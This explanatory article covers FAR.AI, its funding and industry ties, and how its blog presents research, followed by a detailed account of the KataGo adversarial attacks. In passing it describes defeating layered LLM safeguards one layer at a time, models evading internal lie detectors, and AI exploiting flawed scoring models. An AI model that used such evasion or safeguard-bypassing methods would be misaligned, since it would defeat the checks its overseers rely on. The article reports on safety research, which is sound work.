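# FAR.AI's research blog: its origins, authors, methods and reception

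## How FAR.AI began, who funds it and what it studies

FAR.AI is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on AI safety, the field that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Adam Gleave, its chief executive, and Karl Berzins, its president, have led it since 2022. Its blog summarises the organisation's technical papers for researchers, policymakers, journalists and the public, and reports on its workshops and conferences.

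Many of the posts describe attempts to make AI systems fail, and they use a few terms repeatedly. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop a model from giving dangerous help, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give that help anyway. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it, so that people can find and fix its weaknesses.

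### From a service for researchers to an institute

FAR.AI began as the Fund for Alignment Research, or FAR, which announced in July 2022 that it was hiring engineers and communication specialists. ("Alignment" is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.) Its listed leaders were Ethan Perez, who had just finished a PhD at New York University; Adam Gleave and Scott Emmons, PhD students at UC Berkeley; and Claudia Shi, a PhD student at Columbia. They had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution through which to hire them, while many talented people wanted to work on AI safety but could find no way in. The Fund would hire these people to work on the researchers' projects.

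The four called this "a technical team as a service" to distinguish it from the work of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an older charity that mostly hired people at its partners' request. FAR would recruit, train and manage its own staff, and provide their labour for free until it could bill heavy users at cost.

In practice the Fund's main clients were its own leaders. An advertisement for an *Operations Manager* from the same month listed six full-time-equivalent staff and four core partners (Perez, Gleave, Emmons and Shi). Two professors, Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and David Krueger at Cambridge, had trial collaborations with the Fund. Its later change into an institute with its own agenda was therefore smaller than it looks. The Fund had also warned from the start that if demand exceeded what its staff could handle, it would choose the projects it considered most promising.

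Before it became a legal entity, FAR operated under the tax exemption of Players Philanthropy Fund, an established charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor. FAR could not hire employees directly under this arrangement, so its staff worked as contractors. That ended after October 2022, when, according to FAR.AI's page *We are committed to transparency*, the organisation incorporated as its own research nonprofit. Its legal name is FAR AI, Inc., and the new name was in use by December 2022, the date given for a $625,000 grant in Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*.

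Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was funding the work before FAR.AI officially began. It gave $425,800 to the Fund for Alignment Research, "led by Ethan Perez", so that Perez could hire four engineers for projects on misalignment in language models. In its entry for a follow-up grant of $463,693, Open Philanthropy mentions support from October 2021, which is almost certainly that first grant. FAR.AI dates its inception to July 2022 in its end-of-year review, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). These dates are consistent if 2021 marks the start of a grant-funded project under Perez, and 2022 the public launch and incorporation. It is less clear whether Perez was already using the name in 2021 or whether the foundation filed the grant under a name that came later.

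FAR.AI now presents Gleave and Berzins as its co-founders, although Berzins was not among the four leaders of July 2022. His background is in business rather than AI research. His profile, *Karl Berzins*, lists an engineering and commerce education, management jobs at the conglomerate Swire, and a period as acting chief operating officer of Advanced Navigation, an Australian robotics company. He was FAR.AI's chief operating officer by the end of 2023 and later became president. The title of co-founder fits the corporation of October 2022 better than the Fund that preceded it, but Gleave signed the newsletter *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024) as "Founder & CEO" rather than co-founder. Of the other three original leaders, Shi appears on the staff page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, as an outside collaborator, and Perez and Emmons are not listed.

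By December 2023 FAR.AI was calling itself an "incubator and accelerator" for AI safety research and doing most of that research in-house. It argued that some research programmes are too big for a single academic and of no interest to a company that must make a profit. An institute could try several of these at small scale and then put more people on the ones that worked. Deciding which agendas deserved help, which the leaders had done during busy periods in 2022, had become FAR.AI's main work.

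FAR.AI also continued parts of its old service. Open Philanthropy gave it $645,750 for independent researchers whom Perez would mentor, and another $100,000 for a project led by Alex Tamkin on a more interpretable kind of neural network. In March 2023 FAR.AI opened FAR.Labs, a coworking space in Berkeley that had about 40 members by the end of that year. It also became a fiscal sponsor itself, for the Safe AI Forum, which brings together scientists from China and the West. The Forum became independent in 2025.

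### What it studies

In 2023, FAR.AI divided its research into robustness, value alignment and model evaluation. In robustness, it studied whether more capable systems are harder to fool. The main example was the discovery of weaknesses in Go programs that play better than any human. In value alignment, it looked for better ways to teach a system what people want. In one project from October 2023, the researchers used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to score how well a simulated agent was doing, so that a person could set the agent's task in a written sentence. Model evaluation covered ways to test whether a model is safe, such as a competition to find tasks at which larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called "inverse scaling".

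At that time, FAR.AI counted interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network, as a branch of evaluation. Its example was "codebook features", a method that forces a network to express its internal activity through a limited set of discrete codes, which are easier for a person to inspect than long lists of numbers.

The 2026 scheme is quite different, with two headings on FAR.AI's *Research* page, "AI Security & Red-Teaming" and "Deception". Most of the old robustness and evaluation work now falls under red-teaming, with the emphasis on attacking models that companies sell or release. A representative project, STACK, attacks layered safeguards by defeating the layers one at a time. It succeeded on 71% of requests in catastrophic-risk scenarios where conventional attacks never succeeded.

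Deception research covers how to tell when a model is lying or hiding what it can do, and how to train it to be honest. A model trained to avoid setting off a lie detector may become honest or may just learn to beat the detector. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, from February 2026, FAR.AI's researchers trained models on coding tasks against a detector that reads their internal activity. Some models evaded the detector by changing their internal representations, and others by writing justifications along with their deceptive text. Combining the detector's penalty with a strong enough penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour could suppress both kinds of evasion.

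Value alignment is no longer a separate heading, but the deception work still addresses its central question of how to train a model on human preferences. According to a June 2026 post in FAR.AI's *News* listing, when trainers add a lie detector to preference training, undetected deception falls as models get larger, provided the detector's own training data cover the kind of material used in the fine-tuning. Interpretability remains a topic on the blog and also supplies the tools for the deception work. A recent example of interpretability research is *Concept Influence*, a method for tracing an unwanted behaviour back to the training data responsible for it. The researchers also found that simple approximations do at least as well as the standard technique for such tracing and run more than 20 times faster, though they get worse when the data shift a lot.

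The change of targets from Go programs to commercial models matters more for the blog than the change of headings. Unlike a weakness in a Go program, a weakness in a commercial model is news about a particular company and could hurt its sales. FAR.AI has financial and working relations with some of these companies.

### Staff and money

FAR.AI's growth is easiest to follow in its Form 990, the annual return that American charities file with the IRS. Siviq, a website that republishes these filings, has the 2024 return, which also includes figures for 2022 and 2023.

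| Year | Staff | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 full-time equivalents (July) | $1.5 million in contributions | – |
| 2023 | 11.5 full-time equivalents (December) | $8.1 million | $2.8 million |
| 2024 | 22 employees | $24.3 million | $8.6 million |
| 2025 | 15 researchers, plus other staff | over $30 million in commitments | – |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The 2022 figure probably excludes money that went through the fiscal sponsor, and the 2025 figure is promised money, some of it for several years ahead. The staff counts mix full-time equivalents, employees and researchers. FAR.AI's undated staff page lists 43 people, 20 of them technical staff.

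In 2024, FAR.AI took in $15.7 million more than it spent. Most of the surplus was restricted by donors to particular uses, and such funds rose from $1.4 million to $14.8 million over the year. Part of the increase may be the $12 million that, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page, Open Philanthropy gave it to pass on to other researchers. FAR.AI paid out $1.46 million in such grants that year. It spent about $3 million on its own research, roughly a third of all spending, $2 million on events and $1.1 million on the coworking space.

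In January 2026, FAR.AI announced the previous year's funding commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. It named five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team, and train at least 20 fellows annually.

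FAR.AI called these funders "diverse", but most of the money seems to have come from one of them. The foundation now called Coefficient Giving recommended a grant of $28,675,000 over three years in September 2025, according to the copy of its grant entry in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The stated purposes (more technical staff, a governance team, internships and fellowships) match the plans in FAR.AI's announcement. If the total was a little over $30 million, this grant made up more than nine-tenths of it. The same foundation had earlier paid for the FAR.Labs office and, in 2024, given $1.8 million to FAR.AI's events programme.

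The other contributions whose amounts are public are smaller. Longterm Wiki lists $200,000 plus $719,000, including matching funds, from the investor Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Schmidt Sciences supports a project on AI-driven deception and disinformation. In its third-quarter newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI also thanked the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for funding.

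### Ties to the companies it tests

Some of the money comes from the AI industry through the AI Safety Fund. AI developers and philanthropies set up the fund in late 2023 with a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has managed the fund directly since another institute stopped managing it in 2025. FAR.AI has not said how much it received. Given the fund's size and the number of projects it supports, the sum is probably a small part of the $30 million.

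FAR.AI tests models for developers, sometimes before release, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It also publishes its own attacks on the same companies' products, and since July 2026 it has compared their safeguards in a public AI Security Leaderboard. It advises governments on AI security and leads a consortium that is building tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the European Union's AI Office.

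FAR.AI's written consulting policy is to charge for-profit developers market rates where practical, so as not to subsidise them, and to limit revenue from such developers, or from charities acting on their behalf, to 10% of its annual total. It was probably well below that limit in 2024, when its tax return listed $429,091 in earned revenue from all sources, or 1.8% of income. That figure would not include any industry money received as grants, and the policy has no specific rule for the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI also promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for these developers, but gives no figure alongside the promise.

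FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that reveal nothing confidential, and says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted this right. It may hold back a finding to prevent harm, for instance until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from its competitors. It signs non-disclosure agreements and acknowledges that it often cannot comment on its tests of unreleased models. Most important for the blog, it rules out any agreement that would limit what it can say about publicly available models. It also promises to state in its publications whether paid consulting informed the research. In the newsletter about GPT-5, it did not mention whether OpenAI had paid for the testing.

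The consulting policy is fairly new. A version of the same page, *Financials and Transparency*, that FAR.AI wrote before mid-2024 had rules on bribery and whistleblowing but none on consulting.

A separate conflict-of-interest policy covers the personal interests of FAR.AI's officers and directors, such as Gleave's seat on the board of METR, another organisation that evaluates frontier models. On its 2024 return, FAR.AI reported that it had three board members, two of them independent, and that its written policy required officers and directors to disclose their interests every year. It also reported that it did not regularly monitor and enforce compliance with the policy.

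## Who writes the blog, how posts are made and who reads them

The blog is the news section of FAR.AI's website, and by 9 November 2026 it listed 57 posts. FAR.AI's tags overlap and some posts have none, so the counts below are based on what each post is about.

| Year | Research posts | Essays and interviews | Event reports | Announcements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
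| 2024 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| 2025 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| 2026 (to 9 November) | 9 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 19 |

A research post explains one of FAR.AI's papers or tests. The announcements include two round-ups of the year's work from late 2023.

FAR.AI published a post about every six weeks in 2023 and every two or three weeks in 2026. Much of the increase came from event reports, as FAR.AI ran more workshops. Only one of the five research posts from 2023 described an attack on a company's product, the programming interfaces of OpenAI's GPT-4. Five of the nine from 2026 report tests of the safeguards on named commercial or downloadable AI products.

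### From paper to post

Most research posts start from a technical paper, and the two usually come out together. Gleave's profile on the FAR.AI site lists his papers and posts, and 15 of the posts have a matching paper. Ten of those posts are dated within three days of their paper. The longest gap is six months, between the first Go paper (dated January 2023 on the site) and its post. For a few items, such as a February 2026 retest of how readily models try to persuade people on extreme topics, the profile gives the same title and summary for both the paper and the post, so the post seems to be the publication.

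The Go work shows how the blog rewrites papers. The abstract of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) opens with the attack and its win rates, and ends with the conclusion that "even superhuman AI systems may harbor surprising failure modes". The blog turned that conclusion into a headline, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean et al., 2023), which drops the "may" but narrows the claim to Go. Other headlines depart further from the paper. "STACK: Adversarial Attacks on LLM Safeguard Pipelines" became "Layered AI Defenses Have Holes", and a paper on data poisoning and scaling laws became "GPT-4o Guardrails Gone".

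The byline and a two-sentence summary appear below the headline. The body of the Go post begins with the 2016 defeat of the champion Lee Sedol by the program AlphaGo, then describes how an amateur beat an even stronger program. It defines "threat model" (what the attacker is assumed to know and control) before using it, includes a picture of the rules of Go, and explains how such programs learn in a box that readers can skip. The long closing section on "implications" is an argument that the result matters for AI systems in general. The post ends with links to the paper and the project website, a hiring notice, and thanks to three people for comments on drafts, including Claudia Shi, who had helped to start the organisation, and Lawrence Chan, who now sits on its board.

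Inconsistencies can remain after this editing. The introduction to the Go post gives the attack a 94% win rate against a superhuman version of the program, with 8% of the computing power used to train it. Further down, the figures are 96% and 14%, with no explanation for the difference.

FAR.AI also copies many of its posts to forums where AI safety researchers debate, mainly LessWrong, a general discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, its more technical sister site. Organisational news goes to the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. These copies draw replies, which FAR.AI's own pages lack. Under the LessWrong copy of the Go post, one of the authors explained that the team had written it for "a fairly broad audience" and had therefore left out much of the reasoning behind the research programme. A reader asked whether the weakness came from convolutions, a network design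 that processes the board in small patches. The reply was that it might. Networks with larger patches had done no better, but the authors did not consider that test conclusive.

The Alignment Forum version of a post can differ considerably from the blog version. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The blog summary begins with the finding that extra thinking time helps the network plan. The forum version begins with "mesa-optimizers", networks that develop internal goals which may differ from what their trainers intended. This makes the post more interesting to specialists but nearly unreadable for anyone else.

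Other institutions occasionally reprint the posts. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley published the opening of the Go post two weeks after the original, under the title *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023). The center's interest was not entirely independent, because its founder, Stuart Russell, co-authored the Go paper.

In July 2025, FAR.AI added a notice to its February 2025 post on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, calling the post an interim report. A longer paper on the attack method came out the same month. Other edits seem to go unmarked. *What's New at FAR.AI* is dated 1 December 2023 but describes, in the past tense, a New Orleans workshop from later that month. When new models have overtaken its results, FAR.AI has tended to write a new post and leave the old one up, as it did with the persuasion tests.

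### What the job advertisements ask for

FAR.AI's advertisements for communications staff are the best evidence of whom it wants to reach, and they show its intended audience widening. The July 2022 launch notice, *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research (We're Hiring!)*, advertised for freelance science communicators to explain results to "the AI research community and key stakeholders". They would work 10 to 40 hours a week at $30 to $80 an hour, and would receive either co-authorship or an acknowledgement.

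The job advert *Technical Communications Specialist (Expression of Interest)* describes blog posts for a reader who is "technically knowledgeable (but not necessarily expert)". Its web address is from 2022, but the text must date from December 2023 or later because it mentions 12 staff and describes the New Orleans workshop as a past event. Applicants spent eight paid hours writing a short post about a safety paper, then did a paid 40-hour trial. FAR.AI wrote that several of its projects were waiting for someone to communicate their results. It also quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming, who thought that at least half the time on a research project should be spent presenting it.

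By late 2025 the work looked more like a press office's. The job advert *Senior Communications Manager* lists turning papers and red-teaming findings into accurate summaries, managing embargoes, pitching stories to journalists and securing one to three good media placements a quarter. *Digital Media Manager*, an advert from around the turn of 2026, adds paid advertising campaigns and posts on five social networks.

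FAR.AI advertised its most ambitious communications role in *Head of Communications* in mid-2026, shortly before it launched its leaderboard of model security. The job comes with a team of four and a starting budget of $1 million a year. The intended audience now includes policymakers and the general public as well as researchers, and the duties include raising Gleave's public profile. The position already existed in autumn 2025, when *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* introduced Samuel Bauer as head of communications, but the more recent copy of *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* lists four communications staff and no head.

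FAR.AI wants this person to protect its reputation as a "trusted neutral source" and also to steer "the narrative on AI safety". These aims are in some tension. Its home page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, presents public communication as a way to give companies an incentive to invest in safety, by testing their models and ranking them. This is a campaigning purpose, and readers should know about it when they see a post reporting that a company's safeguards have failed. An organisation can campaign honestly, though, and the advertisement includes a warning against hype and fearmongering.

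### Who signs the posts

Most research posts carry researchers' bylines. Gleave's profile credits him on 16 of the 22 research posts published by the end of June 2026. Other regular authors, such as Kellin Pelrine, Chris Cundy and Tom Tseng, are members of FAR.AI's technical staff.

Some bylines also include people who worked on the post but not on the paper. Four of the Go paper's 11 authors signed the post, together with Euan McLean, a communications specialist who is not on the paper. The Sokoban post adds ChengCheng Tan, FAR.AI's senior communications specialist, to the seven names on *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 people, the nine on the matching paper, *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), plus Tan and Siao Si Looi, whom an earlier copy of the staff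 page placed in the communications team.

The writers have also done some research. McLean has a PhD in theoretical particle physics and has written scripts for the YouTube channel PBS Space Time. His profile, *Euan McLean*, lists three papers, including the second Go paper and the one on GPT-4's interfaces. Tan has a master's degree in computer science from Stanford and more than 20 years' experience in design and programming. Her profile, *ChengCheng Tan*, doesn't reliably show what she wrote, because it mixes papers with posts and includes the Sokoban and persuasion papers, which don't name her as an author. She seems to have co-authored some of the other papers it lists.

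FAR.AI has kept its 2022 promise to credit its communicators. As a result, readers cannot tell from a byline alone who wrote the prose and who ran the experiments. To find out, they have to compare the byline with the paper's author list.

A third byline, *FAR.AI Staff*, appears on eight posts: seven event reports and one announcement of a European contract. Tan's profile includes other event reports, on the New Orleans, Vienna and Bay Area workshops.

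### Interviews, talks and event reports

The longest departure from the usual format is *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a series with a single author. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 because he thought many of the field's opinions existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversation. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one, and what mistakes the safety community had made.

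Seven respondents expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, probably larger and with some additions, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The conversations wandered, so these counts are minimums. They include only respondents who raised a view and agreed with it, and some of the 17 may never have discussed it. McLean concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think.

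McLean openly acknowledged that everyone in his sample already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and that nobody came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old and influential safety organisation that many of the respondents criticised. He had approached some of its staff, but none was available. His list of limitations does not mention that the experts he quotes include Gleave, who ran the organisation he worked for, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a FAR.AI researcher. That is a noticeable share of insiders in a sample of only 17. The series is still useful as a record of what a well-connected group believed at the time, and McLean claimed little more for it.

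The copies of *Big Picture AI Safety* also differ slightly. In the EA Forum summary, McLean reports finding more opposition to standard views "than I expected". On FAR.AI's site this has become "than we expected", although the body of the post still uses "I".

Some of the blog's material comes from events. A typical workshop report describes who came and what the speakers argued. Gleave adapted his opening remarks at the San Diego workshop into a post, *AI in 2025*, which includes the 23-minute video. FAR.AI also publishes transcripts of some guest talks, such as *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, and recordings of the weekly seminar at its Berkeley office. This material is closer to conference proceedings than to a blog, and it gives people who were not invited some idea of what happened.

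### How far it reaches

FAR.AI does not publish readership figures for the blog, though it almost certainly has them, since its digital media manager's duties include monitoring web traffic. Its quarterly newsletter summarizes recent posts in a paragraph or two each and links to recordings and interactive demonstrations, but does not include a subscriber count.

The easily found figures for FAR.AI's forum posts are small. On the EA Forum's page *FAR AI*, the December 2023 round-up of the organisation's news has 68 points (a weighted count of votes) and the companion round-up of its research has 14, with no comments on either. The 2022 launch notice has 74 points and three comments on the forum's page for the Fund. These posts are mostly about the organisation, though, and the long argument under the Go post on LessWrong suggests that a surprising result draws far more discussion. Points on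 a forum for effective altruists are also weak evidence of interest among officials or journalists, the readers FAR.AI now most wants.

Press coverage reaches more people than the forums do. FAR.AI's advertisements cite coverage in the Financial Times, Nature News and MIT Technology Review, and Scientific American has covered the Go research. The claim that Congress has cited FAR.AI's research is unconfirmed. No hearing, report or speech has been identified as its source, and the advertisements don't mention such a citation, even where they list the organisation's achievements.

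Evidence of official interest is stronger in Europe, where the European Commission chose FAR.AI in early 2026 to lead the consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to the newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment*, the Commission awarded the contract by tender, and FAR.AI's core partners are SaferAI and SecureBio. The consortium has about a year to build tests, describe how advanced models could add to these risks, assess particular models and check whether proposed safeguards work. The contract shows that the Commission trusts FAR.AI's expertise, but not that its officials read the blog.

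FAR.AI has also tried to reach the press directly. In November 2025, it and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism held a workshop in Washington on covering artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The speakers included former White House AI advisers Ben Buchanan and Dean Ball, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, New York legislator Alex Bores, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. The newsletter describes the workshop as a source of contacts and "clearer frameworks" for future stories. It calls the workshop a half-day event, while the blog calls it a "day-long conversation".

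### Compared with other outlets

FAR.AI's posts also appear on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which carry work by many authors, publish new posts every day, and let readers object in public. FAR.AI's own blog has a single publisher and publishes a couple of times a month. Newcomers can follow its posts more easily, but they are less likely to see objections to them.

In the advertisement *Contributing Writer Technical*, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, seeks outside writers with machine-learning experience to help draft papers and to write and curate its ML Safety Newsletter, which covers developments across the field. FAR.AI's research posts, by contrast, are nearly all about its own work, and the people who did the work usually sign them. The posts are therefore a better source than the newsletter on a particular experiment, but less useful for comparing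 that experiment with other groups' work.

The Center is also more open about wanting a mass audience. In *Communications Lead (Research Translation)*, it calls public awareness the biggest bottleneck in AI safety and aims to maximise attention to the subject. FAR.AI's advertisements have moved in that direction since 2022, but it still writes most of its research posts for readers who are willing to read an explanation of the method.

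## The Go research and the dispute over what it showed

In March 2023, FAR.AI's researchers used its Go experiments as evidence for a broader argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. They began by claiming that a moderately well-funded attacker can make any current machine-learning system that does something non-trivial fail. Image classifiers were the best-studied case. The best one at the time correctly labelled 91% of the pictures in a standard test. A leading defence could guarantee correct labels for 77.8% of pictures if an attacker made extremely small changes, but for only 54.6% if the changes were larger, though still invisible to people.

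The researchers then argued, using Go as evidence, that greater ability alone would not fix this. Their last argument was about how developers train AI. Many plans for aligning a powerful model use a second model, a "helper", to score its answers or check it for faults. If the helper has a flaw, the main model can earn a high score by exploiting that flaw instead of doing the task.

They rated this risk as high when a model trains against a learned imitation of human preferences, and when AIs help people supervise other AIs. They rated it lower for models that copy human examples, because these models have no score to inflate, and for tools that only inspect a finished model. These ratings were subjective, as were their estimates of when researchers would solve the problem: 20% before AI transforms the world, 45% afterwards and 35% never. They preferred to look for alignment methods that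 work even with a faulty helper, because a large field had already spent a decade on robustness with modest results.

The main objection in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* was that ordinary training already corrects for poor robustness. When a chatbot learns to exploit a flaw in the model that scores it, human raters mark down the odd answers, and the scoring model learns from their ratings. On this view, poor robustness requires extra human ratings and does little else. If the correction failed, the product would be worse, and its maker would want to fix it anyway.

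Gleave replied that the number of ratings needed might grow exponentially. He also worried that rewarding bad behaviour for a time could create something in the model that later training would only teach it to hide. But he called himself "a relative optimist" and thought improved versions of existing methods might be enough. He later accepted most of the objection for this kind of training, though not for tasks too complicated for a person to judge, where nobody can supply the correction.

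Another reader pointed out that fragile AIs can be useful, since people could trick a misbehaving model into revealing what it had done. Gleave agreed but expected the opportunity to be brief, because a capable enough system would fix its own weaknesses.

### Two ways to beat KataGo

KataGo is a free, open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. It then searches through ways the game might continue. How well it plays depends largely on how much it searches before each move, which is measured in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays like a top-100 European player with no search, and better than any human with 128 or more visits.

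Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversarial policy, a program built only to beat one particular opponent, by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo. It started from random play and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. As it improved, the researchers gave it harder opponents, first later versions of KataGo and then the latest version with more and more search.

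The first attack, from 2022, got KataGo to end games too early. The attacker secured one corner, let KataGo spread over the rest of the board, put a few hopeless stones in KataGo's area and passed. KataGo, far ahead by human standards, passed too, which ended the game. Under the automatic scoring rules, the empty points around the hopeless stones counted for neither player, so the attacker won with its corner. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

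The researchers then patched KataGo to pass only when it had no useful move left. The first attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version. The researchers then trained an attacker against that version, and Gleave later recalled that they considered cancelling the run shortly before the attacker's win rate jumped.

The new attack exploits KataGo's misjudgement of large circular groups. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker makes a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones, and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as almost impossible to capture. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

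This attacker is otherwise a very poor player. Human amateurs beat it easily, and when the researchers put it on a public Go server for a month, novices could beat it too. Since KataGo beats professionals, the attacker's wins against it are good evidence that the attacker exploits a specific fault in KataGo and is not a stronger player.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving it nine free stones, a head start that a professional would almost never lose with. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Wang and colleagues call him "a Go expert", while Gleave and colleagues, in the blog post, call him "an amateur Go player". A strong amateur can be both, but the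 blog's wording makes the win sound more surprising.

### Why the win rates differ

The paper went through several versions, each with a different headline win rate. An early abstract of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, gives a win rate above 50% against "near-superhuman" KataGo. Another workshop's copy, under the same title, gives more than 80%.

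| Version | Attack | KataGo's search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2022 | Early ending | None | Over 99% |
| First version, 2022 | Early ending | 64 visits | Over 50% |
| Second workshop abstract, 2022 | Early ending | "Near-superhuman" | Over 80% |
| January 2023 abstract | Induced blunders | "Superhuman" | Over 77% |
| Conference paper, 2023 | Circular group | None | 100% |
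| Conference paper, 2023 | Circular group | 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| Conference paper, 2023 | Circular group | 1 million visits | 82% |
| Conference paper, 2023 | Circular group | 10 million visits | 72% |

The 64-visit setting comes from a report by Synced (2022), an AI news site. The two workshop abstracts are otherwise almost identical, so the attacker had probably improved between them. The figure fell to 77% in January 2023, but by then the researchers were attacking KataGo at superhuman strength and making it blunder instead of ending games early. FAR.AI's page for the paper by Wang and colleagues still shows the January abstract under the later title, so it gives 77% where the conference paper gives 97%.

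The conference figure also depends on which version of KataGo the attacker faced. At 4,096 visits, the attacker won 97.3% of games against the ordinary program and 95.7% against the patched one, which the blog rounds to 96%.

More search helps KataGo but is not a practical defence. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on good home hardware and still loses most games. The researchers played only 50 games at that setting, so its true loss rate could plausibly be between 58% and 84%. The figure in the March 2023 argument is 76%.

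It is less clear how well the early-ending attack worked against search. In the March argument, FAR.AI wrote that this attacker loses once KataGo searches just 32 positions, which seems inconsistent with a 50% win rate at 64 visits. The two figures probably describe different attackers. The attacker in the conference paper had trained only against KataGo without search.

### Three objections

Many Go players doubted that the first attack was a real defeat, since KataGo lost only under a computer scoring rule. Gleave and colleagues answered that KataGo had trained mostly under that rule and had no information about how people settle a finished game, so its immunity under human rules was luck. They were right that the mistake was genuine, but on its own it would have been weak evidence about advanced AI in general. The circular attack largely settled the dispute, because Pelrine used it under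 normal human playing conditions.

By then the press had covered the early-ending trick. The 2022 abstract explains that the attacker wins by "tricking KataGo into ending the game prematurely". DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *Champion Model Is No Go*, describes KataGo as ending the game when the attacker "is in a winning position", which is true only under the computer rule. Discover's *Adversarial Attack Beats Near-Superhuman AI Go Player* says the work "lays to rest" the idea that such programs might be invulnerable. In the July 2023 blog post, Gleave and colleagues call the same attack "the less impressive of the two" and give the Go players' objection. The post was more cautious about this finding than the press, but Gleave and colleagues wrote it after the better attack.

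A more technical objection is that the flaw reflects one kind of network and a gap in its training data. David Wu, KataGo's creator, gave the most detailed account in a LessWrong discussion. In KataGo's convolutional network, information passes only between neighbouring points. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to count the empty points next to it. Wu suggested that the network does this by passing a running count from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the count can circle back and include the same empty points again. He estimated that large vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training did little to push the network towards a better method.

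Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right, and he had some evidence. When he edited a position to break the ring but left the rest of the fight intact, KataGo's error disappeared. Wang and colleagues also found that a few channels in one layer of the network responded very differently to positions with and without a ring.

At first FAR.AI's best reply was that other programs had the same weakness. Without retraining, its attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Gleave and colleagues point out that the best human players would struggle to win even 1%. A DeepMind team had also beaten a copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. But all the Go programs known to share the ring weakness used convolutional networks, so ruling out the network design as the cause took a further experiment in 2024.

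The third dispute was about the word "superhuman". The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected that strong human players now beat the strongest programs. A commenter replied that people had not found the trick themselves but had learned it from a program trained against KataGo at considerable expense. The commenter added that if someone could play millions of training games against a simulated Magnus Carlsen and then use what the computer found to beat the real one, it would be debatable who had won.

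Both sides have a point, because they use "superhuman" to mean different things. KataGo is superhuman if the word means that it reliably beats professionals who play normally, but not if it means that no person can beat it. FAR.AI's argument depends on the difference between these meanings, so the word is fair as long as the first meaning is clear. *Beyond the Board*, the follow-up blog post by Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024), uses "supposedly superhuman" in one sentence and "far superhuman" in the next. The second phrase is open to the complaint that FAR.AI is hyping the system it criticises, since beating a stronger KataGo is more impressive. The phrase accurately describes KataGo's strength in normal play, but "supposedly" makes little sense if that is the intended meaning.

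People also disagreed about whether the result was surprising. Gleave wrote that when he began the project, about half the people who commented on it thought he was very unlikely to find such a weakness, while the other half thought one so obviously existed that there was no point in demonstrating it.

### The attempts to repair KataGo

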